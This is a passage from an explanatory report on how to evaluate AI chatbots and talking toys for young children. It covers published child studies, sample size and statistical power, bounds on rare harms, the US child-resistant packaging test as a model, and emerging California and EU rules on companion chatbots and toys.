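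Mei, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested PACEE, an assistant that helps parents talk with children about emotions. It listens to the conversation and offers the parent suggestions, pictures and sentences to use. Sixteen parents and their children, aged three to six, had one conversation using PACEE and one using Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot. One conversation was about not coming first and the other about performing on stage. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the systems and the topic paired with each, so that a livelier topic would not make one system look better.

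Conversations lasted about 15 minutes with PACEE and nine with Doubao. The children spoke 370 words on average with PACEE instead of 165, and used 19 emotion words instead of ten. Mei and colleagues describe this as richer emotional expression, but emotion words made up a similar share of what the children said, about 5% with PACEE and 6% with Doubao. For parents, the share was 7% with both.

The study also can't show whether either assistant is better than a parent and child talking on their own, because both conditions included an AI system and the same five-step guide on the screen. It only compares a specialised assistant with a general one. The team looked for a novelty effect by comparing the first and second halves of each PACEE session and found no decline, but a new device can easily hold a child's interest for 15 minutes.

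### The Fluffo study

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) invited 23 children aged five and six to a university laboratory to tell stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that spoke replies from OpenAI's GPT-4. Each child first spent five minutes drawing a picture with a parent, then told a story based on it in three sessions of up to ten minutes each, one with Fluffo, one with the parent and one with both. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the first two sessions but always put the joint session last.

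During the stories, the children wore a cap for functional near-infrared spectroscopy. The cap shines harmless light through the scalp and measures how much comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood beneath. Active parts of the brain receive more oxygen-rich blood. The method tolerates movement better than most brain scans, but the researchers could use recordings from only 18 of the 23 children.

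Afterwards, an interviewer asked yes-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, and scored each kind of ability from 0 to 5, with one point for each "yes". Fluffo averaged 4.4 for knowing and learning, 4.0 for seeing and hearing, 3.7 for imagination and 3.6 for emotions. Parents scored between 4.6 and 5.0. The children thus credited the chatbot with many mental abilities, though fewer than a parent. However, any bias towards answering "yes" would have raised Fluffo's scores, and asking the same questions about a teddy bear would have shown by how much.

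The children's conversation and preferences pointed in different directions:

| | Fluffo alone | Parent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational turns per minute | 1.6 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Children who liked this session best (of 19) | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Children who chose this for next time (of 20, one unsure) | 6 | 3 | 10 |

Children exchanged turns with their parents more than four times as often as with Fluffo, a talking panda, yet few chose the parent-only session as their favourite. These preferences may not last, because Fluffo was a novelty. Children who thought Fluffo had more abilities did not take more turns with it.

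The main brain result was in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is active when people work out what someone else is thinking. When children were alone with Fluffo, those who thought it could see and hear more had higher activity there (a correlation of 0.68). When the parent joined in, the correlation was negative (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that children who believe the chatbot perceives them work harder to guess its intentions, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining odd replies.

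That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the fixed order of the sessions allows a simpler explanation. By the third session the children had already talked to Fluffo and told the story twice, so familiarity alone could have reduced the effort. The researchers acknowledge this. They could have rotated the three sessions so that each came first, second and third equally often, with seven or eight children in each order. However, a child who met Fluffo alongside a parent first might then have learned how to handle it before being alone with it.

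The researchers measured brain activity in each session against the child's own average over all three, so higher activity in one session tends to appear as lower activity in another. Activity with the parent alone was unrelated to the children's beliefs about Fluffo. The rise with Fluffo alone and the fall in the joint session are therefore partly the same finding, and neither shows directly that a parent calmed the child.

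Children with more activity in this area while alone with Fluffo also reported feeling more scared (a correlation of 0.59). This deserves a follow-up, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot frightened them. The interviewer asked about fear only once, after all three sessions, and the average answer was 1.27 on a scale that started at 1. The researchers also tested several moods and sessions without correcting for the chance that one would correlate by luck. All the children were white and most of their parents had degrees, so the results may not apply to other families.

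### Adults who control or check the replies

In an experiment with five-year-olds, a researcher read every reply that a general-purpose language model wrote for Fluffo before the synthetic voice spoke it. This is a strong safeguard because unsuitable replies never reach the child, but it also makes the experience less like what a family would have at home. Because the researcher also removes the model's mistakes, the results describe an AI system working with a careful adult.

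Checking each reply also takes time, which leaves room for fewer turns in a ten-minute session, so the safeguard may account for part of the gap between 1.6 and 7.0 turns a minute. Fluffo's long replies and the speech recogniser probably slowed the conversation too. Evaluators who use this technique should record how long each check took and keep every reply that the checker changed or blocked, because those replies are evidence about the product even though no child heard them.

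In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator controls a character that the child is led to believe is acting on its own. This lets researchers test an idea before anyone has built the technology. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Carter and colleagues (2017) with the cartoon *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. In the original programme, Mickey asks a question, waits ten seconds and then praises the viewer, whether or not the child has answered. Children answered 35% of his questions. When a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as each child finished speaking, they answered 73%. The experimenter changed only the timing, so the experiment shows that a well-timed reply can lead children to answer much more often.

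*Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children* (Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) compared a small humanoid robot called NAO with a woman. Sixty-two French children aged three to six were randomly assigned to one or the other, and spent about 20 minutes naming body parts, copying movements and recognising emotions. The robot played recordings of the woman's voice so that every child heard the same sentences. Because an experimenter operated the robot from a tablet, the study doesn't show that an AI system could time its replies as well.

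Children did about equally well with the robot and the woman on most tasks, though when copying sequences of movements, older children outperformed younger ones by a wider margin with the woman. The study had a 91% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but only a 29% chance of detecting a small one, so it could easily have missed a small advantage for either. The woman wore a face mask because of COVID-19, stayed as neutral as possible and gave no encouragement, unlike most nursery teachers. The results suggest that a robot run by a person can give simple instructions about as well as a deliberately impassive adult.

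Live monitoring interferes least with the conversation, which keeps its natural pace. In *Adapting AI to the Moment* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 21 parents talked with their children, aged six to eight, with help from an AI system, while the team remotely monitored its output for harmful content. In the PACEE study, the researchers also left the room to make the children more comfortable and followed the session from elsewhere. However, someone watching remotely may see a bad reply only when the family does, and can then prevent only later ones.

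| Technique | Who supplies the replies | When an adult can step in | What the results describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator | A person, live or by choosing recordings | Before every reply | How children respond to an idea for a product |
| Screened replies | The AI system | Before every reply | The AI system with its worst replies removed and extra pauses |
| Live monitoring | The AI system | Usually after a reply appears | The AI system nearly as families would use it |

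### Whom children believe

Researchers can also run an experiment on children's trust, which matters for toys that state falsehoods fluently. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the selective trust task, in which a child first watches two speakers name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always incorrectly. The speakers then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the researcher asks the child what it is called. Preschoolers usually choose the name from the speaker who was right before.

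*People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023) reports a version with Canadian three- and five-year-olds in which the robot NAO named objects correctly and a woman named them incorrectly. According to The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?*, the children watched a video over Zoom in which the woman called a ball a shoe and a cup a dog. The robot and the woman then gave different nonsense names, such as "mido" and "toma", to things like a roll of twine and the top of a turkey baster. Three-year-olds showed no preference, while five-year-olds were much more likely to accept the robot's name.

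The results were similar when the researchers replaced NAO with Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck, so the five-year-olds were not simply responding to a humanlike body. Most of them also said that the robots had mechanical parts inside, so they knew the robots were machines. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar change with age when the speakers used gestures instead of words.

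Three-year-olds can take a speaker's mistakes into account, even though they showed no preference in the Canadian study. *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018) tested 102 three-year-olds with pairs of robots and found that they trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, especially if they thought the robots had minds. Much of the difference between the results comes from what the children were comparing. The two robots differed only in accuracy, but in the Canadian study accuracy favoured the robot while familiarity favoured the human, and for three-year-olds the two may have cancelled out. Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans* offers a similar explanation, that younger children may go more by who a speaker is and older ones by what the speaker knows.

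Some children may start out favouring machines. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study in which three- to six-year-olds tended to side with a robot when it contradicted a human.

The errors in these experiments are obvious even to a four-year-old, such as calling a ball a shoe. This is worrying for evaluators of AI toys, because a language model is more likely to be wrong about something like why volcanoes erupt, and a child who doesn't know the answer gets no warning that the toy is unreliable. If the toy is right about everything she can check, selective trust could even make her more likely to believe its mistakes. An evaluator could test this by having a toy give one harmless wrong answer that a child can't check, having an adult give the right one, and then asking the child which is true. The researcher would correct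 the mistake before the child leaves.

### Enjoyment, learning and development

An experiment also needs a definition of success. Enjoyment is the easiest outcome to measure and the most inflated by novelty. Learning usually means remembering the content of the story or lesson. Transfer, the ability to use an idea in a new situation, is a better sign that a child has understood it. In the television experiment, children who saw the responsive Elinor scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on transfer questions than those who saw the broadcast. Their advantage over children who saw the scripted version was only 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for a benefit from the AI itself is therefore weakest for transfer, the outcome that would matter most to a teacher.

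Researchers can easily overlook how much children talk with their parents, because a product can reduce that talk while improving a child's test score. In the trial with English learners, the AI group understood the story better, but children who read with a parent talked about it more. A research team that measured both could announce whichever result looked better, so it should name its main outcome before collecting any data. Xu and colleagues registered their plans for the television experiment in advance, so readers can compare the reported results with those plans.

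Few experiments with children this young last for weeks. *AI vs. Parent*, presented in April 2026, covers 150 home literacy sessions over six weeks. Its ten children, aged 3.7 to 7.7 years, learned with both an AI system and their parents. The AI and the parents followed the planned lessons about equally closely. *ABii at School* reports an eight-week pilot of a commercial teaching robot with 24 children in two early childhood classrooms, after which teachers ran it themselves for a period. Studies of this length can show whether children keep using a product after the novelty fades, but with so few children they can detect only large effects on learning.

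A test given ten minutes after a story measures only what a child has taken from that story, so even a well-designed short experiment can't establish how a product affects development. A laboratory session also can't show what the product displaces. If a father stops reading at bedtime because a toy tells good stories, the child may lose more than she gains, and only a study of the family's ordinary evenings would show this.

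In longer trials, families without the toy may buy one partway through, and families whose children dislike it may drop out, leaving a sample that favors the toy. In the television experiment, 21 children left after starting, but this probably did little harm because similar numbers left each group, mostly due to illness or the school's summer closure. Over six months at home, families' reasons for leaving are more likely to involve the product. Researchers can reduce the bias by following up every family they assigned, including those that have stopped using the toy.

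Larger studies are under way or planned. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Enhanced Interactive STEM Media* describes a randomised trial in which about 200 children aged four to eight watch either interactive or ordinary science episodes at home. J-PAL's *Chat2Learn-AI RCT* describes a six-month trial with 1,000 low-income families of preschool and kindergarten children, half of whom will carry on as usual. The AEA RCT Registry lists the trial's end date as December 2027. The trial will measure children's language directly, but its AI texts conversation prompts to parents, and the children never talk to it.

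## How many children are enough

The studies of young children and AI described so far range from eight participants to a planned trial of 1,000 families, and no single number would suit them all. Researchers testing whether children learn more words from a story companion than from a picture book need enough children to detect a difference between two averages. They usually need far more to find out whether a toy ever frightens a child badly, because that may happen to only one child in a hundred.

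### Why so few children take part

Researchers who study babies have described the practical difficulties in most detail. In *Sample Size, Statistical Power, and False Conclusions in Infant Looking-Time Research*, Oakes (2017) reports that many members of an international society for infant studies said they could test at most ten babies a week, divided among several experiments. Even the most productive laboratories generally needed three to six months to finish one experiment, and some researchers needed more than a year.

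Preschoolers are easier to find because a nursery has many of them in one place. But each child needs a parent's permission, an unhurried assent session and an adult who watches for signs of dissent. A fifteen-minute play session can take a researcher an hour before anyone codes the film.

Some children who take part are later excluded from the results. In one experiment in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, researchers tested 49 nine-month-olds and kept 32. They excluded seven babies for fussiness, six for experimenter error, three for equipment failure and one because the baby's face was out of view. Bergmann, Tsuji and colleagues (2018), in *Promoting Replicability in Developmental Research Through Meta-analyses*, found that the typical exclusion rate ranged from 5.9% to 45%, depending on the method. Tasks where the child chose between options lost far fewer participants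 than a common method based on how long babies look at a screen. A team that expects to lose 30% of children has to recruit 223 to finish with 156.

Evaluators of AI toys should be slower than perception researchers to exclude children. A child who cries while a toy is talking to her may be the most important participant in the study, whereas a baby who cries during a film of moving shapes tells researchers little about how babies see shapes.

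### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the number of children and the size of the effect. Effect size is often measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The larger d is, the less the two groups' scores overlap.

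Bergmann and colleagues examined 12 meta-analyses, each on one aspect of language development between birth and age five. Most of the participants were under two. The median effect size was 0.45, and the typical study had 18 children. If each child experiences both conditions, a study with 18 children has a 44% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (its statistical power). With 18 children in each of two separate groups, power falls to 26%.

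A short formula gives the approximate number of children needed in each of two groups:

children per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. For an effect of 0.45, the formula gives 77.5, so researchers need 78 children in each group, or 156 altogether. If every child can experience both conditions, 40 children are enough in total.

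Halving the effect a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of children it needs, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the effect. The power figures below come from *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on trials of educational and therapeutic programmes.

| True effect (d) | Power with 20 children per group | Children per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
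| 0.2 | 10% | 394 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 100 |
| 0.6 | 46% | 45 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 26 |

Even effective programmes seldom have an effect size above 0.3 or 0.4, according to the chapter. In the television experiment with the cartoon character Elinor, the responsive version's advantage over the scripted one was only 0.16. Detecting a difference that small would take about 610 children per group, and the experiment had about 80. Adjusting for differences between the children made the estimate somewhat more precise, but with so few children it is unsurprising that the result depended on four of them.

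A trial with low power can also miss harm. If a toy raised children's distress by 0.4 standard deviations, a trial with 20 children per group would fail to detect the increase about three times in four. A company that wanted to report no evidence of harm would therefore have an incentive to run a small trial.

Researchers must assume an effect size to calculate power in advance, and the first published result is a poor guide. Bergmann and colleagues describe research on whether babies can learn new sound patterns in a laboratory. The largest effect in the earliest article was 0.98, but the combined estimate from all the studies was 0.12. A team that planned for 0.98 would have thought 18 babies gave it 81% power, but the real figure was about 6%. Researchers can more safely start from the smallest effect that would matter to families. For a toy advertised as teaching words, that might be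 four extra words after three months, since few parents would care about half a word.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A significant result from a small study is likely to overstate the true effect. With 18 children in each of two groups, an observed difference must be at least about 0.68 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.45, every significant result in the right direction will therefore be too large by at least half. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so other researchers mostly read these inflated estimates.

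Low power also makes a larger share of published results false. Oakes imagines 200 studies, 100 of effects that exist and 100 of effects that don't. With 20% power, 20 of the studies of real effects reach significance. So do five of the others, because the 5% threshold lets through five in every hundred. If journals publish only those 25 results, one in five is false. With 80% power, the share falls to five in 85, or about 6%.

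Oakes also drew smaller samples from three real experiments to show how much results vary. Each experiment had 32 or 33 babies, which is large for this field. In one, 33 six-month-olds saw a changing display beside an unchanging one, and as a group they clearly preferred the changing one. Oakes then drew two separate sets of 16 from these babies. One set showed a strong preference (p = 0.006), while the other showed no statistically significant preference (p = 0.30). Two laboratories that had each tested one of these sets might therefore have reached different conclusions.

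In another experiment, the full group of 32 ten-month-olds showed no significant response to a new combination of sights and sounds, but one set of 16 did. Oakes then drew 1,000 random samples at each of five sizes, from eight to 24 babies. In the experiment with the changing display, the average preference was close to or below chance in 33% of samples of eight and 22% of samples of 16.

This method probably understates the problem at larger sample sizes. Any two samples of 24 from the same 33 babies must share at least 15, so they resemble each other more than two new samples would. The full groups were also too small to establish the true effects. Oakes recommends 20 to 32 babies per group for studies of this kind, which would be enough to detect effect sizes of about 0.6 measured within each child, but not enough for most comparisons between groups.

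### Helpers and hinderers

A well-known experiment on babies' social preferences shows how hard it can be to settle a question that began with a small sample. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed six- and ten-month-olds a puppet that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character bumped it up the hill and another bumped it down. When offered both characters, babies in both age groups tended to reach for the helper. Oakes lists the experiment among influential studies with only 12 babies in a group.

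Other teams' results varied. In *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, Margoni and Surian combined published and unpublished studies and estimated that about two in three babies choose the kinder character. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed detailed advice from Hamlin in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, but only 16 of their 32 babies reached for the helper.

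If two in three babies prefer the helper, a study of 16 has only about a 17% chance of reaching significance, because at least 13 of them must choose the helper. A nonsignificant result at that size is therefore weak evidence that babies have no preference. An even split among 32 babies is stronger evidence, since a result that low would occur only about 4% of the time if two in three preferred the helper.

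*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger attempt by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. When the characters helped or hindered a climber, 49.34% of babies chose the helper, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object instead, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ significantly from chance.

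One explanation is that the original result was a false positive or came from something other than helping. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* argues that babies were responding to eye-catching events that coincided with the helper's actions. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by comparing the effects of the climber's bouncing and a social cue, and concluded that the result depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

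Another explanation is that babies do prefer helpers but the replication's videos did not elicit that preference. Michael Frank, a co-author of the replication, defends this possibility in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). However many babies took part, they all saw the same set of videos, and some researchers suspect that the action was too fast. Frank adds that in earlier projects of this kind, results differed more between procedures than between populations. He does not find this explanation comforting, because it would mean that a group of experts designed the experiment together and still could not produce the effect.

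Newer evidence also supports Hamlin's side. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports three online experiments with 141 babies in total. In the first, babies looked more at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. Woo and colleagues also note that combined estimates still show a preference for the helper when they include the failed replications. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, an update prompted partly by the ManyBabies result, draws on 181 results from 4,036 children aged up to 32 months.

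These findings can all be right. The ManyBabies project is strong evidence that babies under eleven months don't prefer the helper in those videos, but Woo and colleagues used a different story, tested slightly older babies, and measured looking instead of reaching. The reliability of a combined estimate also depends on the studies in it, and small studies with exciting results are the most likely to be written up.

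Evaluators of AI products can run into the same difficulty. If 500 children all hear the same story from a storytelling toy, researchers learn much more about that story than about the toy. Researchers would do better to give different children different stories and check whether the result holds across them.

### Rare harms

An average can hide a rare harm, such as a toy giving nightmares to two children in a hundred. Before trusting a result that shows no harm, evaluators need to know how likely they were to miss one this rare.

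If a problem affects a share p of children, the chance that none of the n children in a study will have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A study with 14 children, the number in the Cambridge play sessions, has about a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of missing a problem that affects 5% of children.

The same calculation can be reversed to show what a clean result rules out. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

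upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 14 children it gives 21%, a little above the exact limit of 19%. So if none of 14 children is distressed, the true rate of distress could still be almost one in five.

| Children, none affected | 95% upper limit | Chance of missing a problem that affects 5% | Chance of missing a problem that affects 1% |
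|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 49% | 87% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 74% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 299 | 1% | almost none | 5% |

If a toy badly frightens one child in 14, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 34%. That one case is enough to show that the problem can happen and is worth investigating, but not enough to claim that the toy frightens 7% of children.

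Comparing rates takes even more children. Suppose 1% of children have a nightmare after an evening with an ordinary talking toy and 2% after an evening with an AI toy. Researchers would need about 2,300 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this doubling. That is about 4,600 children in total, more than four times as many as the 37 ManyBabies laboratories tested. Thousands of automated conversations can't replace testing with children, because no child takes part in them.

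All these figures are valid only if the harm would appear during the session and observers would recognise it. A limit of 1% from 299 short play sessions does not cover the risk that a child becomes too attached to a toy after two months.

### Why more turns don't replace more children

If 14 children each exchange 50 turns with the toy, the study has 700 observations, but turns from the same child resemble each other. A shy child may give short answers all session, and a child whose speech the toy can't recognise will run into trouble again and again. Fifty turns from one child therefore provide much less information about children in general than one turn from each of 50 children.

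The within-child correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 if turns from one child are no more alike than turns from different children to 1 if they are identical. With m turns per child, the number of independent observations that the data are worth is

effective number = total turns / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 700 turns are equivalent to 700 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 700 / 10.8, or about 65 independent observations. Doubling the sessions to 100 turns per child would raise this only to 67, and 14 children can never provide more than 70 (14 / 0.2), however long the sessions last. Doubling the number of children to 28 instead would give 130.

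If none of the 700 turns upset a child, the upper limit on the rate of upsetting turns is still about 5%, applying the rule of three to the 65 effective observations. Applying it to all 700 turns gives 0.4%, which is too low. For anything that happens once per child, such as whether she wants to take the toy home, there are only 14 observations.

Longer sessions still help measure each child more accurately. A count of pretend play based on 50 turns is more reliable than one based on five.

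Children from the same nursery resemble each other too, since they share teachers, routines and often a neighbourhood. Suppose researchers give an AI toy to four nurseries and an ordinary toy to four others, with 20 children in each. If the correlation within a nursery is only 0.05, the 160 children provide about as much information as 82 independently sampled children. Assigning children to the two toys at random within each nursery avoids most of this loss, though children may then share the toys.

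### The packaging test

At least one product test already uses large groups of preschoolers and has a fixed pass mark. American law requires many medicines and household poisons to come in packaging that is difficult for children under five to open. The federal regulation 16 CFR 1700.20, in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, specifies how to test this packaging with children.

The children are 42 to 51 months old, or about three and a half to just over four years. In each panel of 50, 30% must be 42 to 44 months old, 40% must be 45 to 48 months and 30% must be 49 to 51 months, with nearly equal numbers of boys and girls in each age group. No more than 20% of a panel may come from one site, and no tester may test more than 30% of the children in it.

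Children work in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their own nursery. The tester hands each child a package and says, "Please try to open this for me." After five minutes, the tester silently opens a package at normal speed to show any child who hasn't succeeded how to do it. The children then have another five minutes, and the tester tells those who haven't used their teeth that they may. At the end, the tester warns the children never to open such packages when they are alone.

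According to the CPSC, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, at least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten. The number of openings so far determines whether testing stops:

| Children tested so far | First five minutes: pass | First five minutes: fail | Full ten minutes: pass | Full ten minutes: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
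| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

If the number of children who open the package falls between the pass and fail marks, the testers add another panel of 50. A very good or very bad package therefore needs only 50 children, while a borderline one can need 200.

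The first panel's pass mark is three openings among 50 children, or 6%. It is much stricter than 15% because the true rate could be higher than the observed one. With three openings, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is just under 15%, and a package that 15% of children could open would have only about a 5% chance of three or fewer openings. The gap between the pass mark and 15% shrinks as panels are added and disappears at 200 children, where the pass mark is 30 openings, or exactly 15%.

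Evaluators of AI products could adopt much of this procedure. Setting the pass marks and stopping rules before testing begins prevents a manufacturer from choosing a convenient definition of success afterwards. The narrow age range prevents the results of capable six-year-olds from hiding the difficulties of three-year-olds. Limits on sites and testers prevent one unusual nursery or one encouraging adult from deciding the result. The tester must not call the test a game, say that it is fun or offer a reward. The same rule would also be sensible before asking a child whether she likes a toy.

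Other parts of the packaging test don't suit AI. Observers can easily see whether a child has opened a package, but they can disagree about whether a child is distressed. Every child also receives an identical package, whereas a generative AI toy says something different to each child. Finally, the test gives children ten minutes, which is enough time to open a bottle but far too short for a child to grow attached to a toy.

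The pass mark for packaging doesn't suit toys either. A package that 15% of children can open is still useful because parents can also keep it out of reach, but few parents would accept a toy that left 15% of children in tears. If the acceptable rate were 1%, even a test of 200 children without a single case would be too small to show that a toy met it.

The regulation also handles refusal in a way that evaluators should not copy. If a child refuses after the test has started, the tester reassures her and gently encourages her to try. If the child still refuses, she holds the package in her lap until the other child has finished. Parents must sign a consent form, but the Commission's staff won't disregard a manufacturer's results just because the form is missing.

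Testing in pairs also makes the results less independent, because the two children may talk about the package and watch each other. One child's discovery can lead both to open it, so 50 children in 25 pairs provide somewhat less information than 50 children tested separately. With a talking toy, the loss of information would probably be greater, because both children would take part in the same conversation.

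### What small studies can do

A small study is good at finding problems that affect many children. If half of all three-year-olds can't work out how to stop a toy talking, there is a 97% chance that at least one child in a group of five will have this problem. A problem that affects a third of children will almost certainly appear in a group of 14. A developer who sees such a problem in a handful of sessions can fix it without waiting to learn whether the true rate is 40% or 60%.

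Small studies can detect very large effects. Bergmann and colleagues calculate a power of 99% for studies of how toddlers recognise familiar words, because the effect size was 1.24 and the typical sample was 25 toddlers. Oakes defends small studies as part of scientific discovery, provided that a field doesn't depend on them alone.

When more children aren't available, a more reliable measure can partly make up for it. *Six solutions for more reliable infant research* (Byers-Heinlein, Bergmann and Savalei, 2022) describes reliability as a way to increase power without increasing the sample. Measurement error reduces the observed effect to the true effect multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. Suppose a story companion would improve vocabulary by 0.6 standard deviations on a perfect test. With a reliability of 0.5, the effect would shrink to 0.42, and researchers would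 need about 88 children per group. With a reliability of 0.8, they would need about 55. Training observers properly or adding more words to the test may be cheaper than recruiting 66 more families across the two groups.

### Pooling, online testing and interim looks

Laboratories can also pool their participants. The ManyBabies analysis included 567 babies, about 15 per laboratory, which is roughly what each might have tested in an ordinary study. *How big a sample do I need?* describes the same approach for undergraduates, who join a shared project instead of each running a study too small to answer its question. Teams that study an AI toy this way would have to agree on one coding scheme and use the same version of the toy's software.

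Online sessions save families a journey and let researchers recruit far from a university. Woo and colleagues tested babies over Zoom with recorded puppet shows, so every baby saw the same performance. This could work well for an AI tutor that runs on a tablet. The researcher would have to post a physical toy to the family, and a parent would need to switch it off if the child became upset. Online studies also miss families without a quiet room or a good connection.

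Researchers may be able to study fewer children if they test their hypothesis partway through, but they have to plan this in advance. Oakes gives the example of a team that aims for 48 babies but tests after 24 and stops if the result is already clear. If researchers test at the 5% threshold both halfway and at the end, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. Lowering the threshold to about 2.9% for each test keeps that chance at 5%.

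Without such a plan, researchers may keep adding children until a result becomes significant. Bergmann and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 12 meta-analyses. In four of them, studies with larger samples found smaller effects, as one would expect if teams had added babies when results were weak. But teams that correctly expected a small effect and planned a larger sample would produce the same pattern, so it is only weak evidence that teams added babies after seeing their results.

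An interim look also helps with safety. Researchers can decide in advance to end the study if a certain number of children become distressed, which spares those who have not yet taken part.

### Who is missing

A large sample can still leave out the children most likely to have trouble. The packaging regulation excludes children with an obvious physical or mental handicap, and Oakes reviewed only studies of healthy babies born at full term. Researchers often exclude such children to reduce variation, which raises statistical power. But that variation matters when testing a talking toy, because a child who stammers, is deaf in one ear or speaks another language at home may have a much harder time being understood.

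Diversity among the children matters when a system has to understand their speech, because a recogniser trained mostly on one accent is likely to give different results for different children. Frank's observation that populations differed less than procedures may not apply here, since he was writing about experiments in which babies watched or listened and no machine had to understand what they said.

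A small random sample may include few or no children from less common groups. If 5% of children have a speech difficulty, a sample of 14 has about a 49% chance of including none of them. A sample of 100 would include about five. If none of those five had a problem with the toy, the upper limit on the problem rate for children with speech difficulties would still be 45%. Evaluators therefore have to recruit more children from such groups than random sampling would supply, and report those children's results separately.

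Showing that a product works better for some children than for others takes an even larger sample. Suppose an AI tutor improves learning by 0.45 standard deviations for children who speak English at home and does nothing for those who don't. Even with equal numbers of each group, detecting that difference takes about four times as many children as detecting an overall effect of the same size, or 312 in each condition instead of 78. In the Beijing experiment, a chatbot seemed to help children with weaker language skills less, but there were only 148 children across four conditions. Other teams need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on that pattern.

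## Putting the methods together before release

A toy maker could interview ten children, film five more and publish whichever results it liked. An evaluation is more trustworthy if the maker has to decide beforehand which study to run first and what result would stop the toy's release. The law leaves most of those decisions to the maker.

### What the law requires

None of the toy rules described below, whether in force or on the way in the United States, the UK or the EU, requires a company to test a talking toy with children before selling it. A new California statute, Adam's Law, comes closest. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and its text appears in *SB 1119* (2026), a page from the legislation-tracking service GovBuddy. The law covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship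 across several interactions.

From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children, including physical harm and severe psychological harm, before it makes a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in California. A company that relies only on public benchmarks has to justify running no other tests, but it doesn't have to involve a child.

A company that lets children use its chatbot has a separate duty to test the interface with "representative samples of child users and parents" by 1 January 2028, and every two years after that. These tests are meant to check that children and parents can find and use the safety features. A company could therefore launch a story companion in July 2027, wait until December to test it with children, and comply without finding out whether the stories frightened them.

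California treats toys more strictly. *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026), a second statute signed the same day, bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. The ban covers physical products for play by children under 16, with no exception for toys that have passed tests. The text has no start date, so under California's usual rule the ban should begin on 1 January 2027. Until 2031, Adam's Law will therefore matter mainly for apps and for any talking toys outside the ban. A toy that forgets every conversation might fall outside it, because the toy may not be able to sustain a relationship, but courts would have to decide.

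American federal toy rules, which incorporate an industry standard called ASTM F963, concentrate on physical hazards such as small parts, magnets and toxic metals. They don't require any test of what a toy says, but federal law already requires child-resistant packaging to be tested with preschoolers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) goes further on psychological harm, but mostly in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. One recital says the safety assessment should, "where appropriate", consider risks to mental health from digitally connected toys. MediaLaws' *Talking Toys* points out that the regulation gives no method for assessing these risks, leaves the hazards of AI to other laws such as the AI Act, and doesn't cover a children's chatbot that isn't part of a physical toy.

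Under the EU regulation's binding text, toys must not endanger health or safety when children use them in foreseeable ways. Neither that rule nor the regulation's list of manufacturers' duties mentions trials with children. Most of the regulation applies only from 1 August 2030, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), and a 2009 directive governs toys until then.

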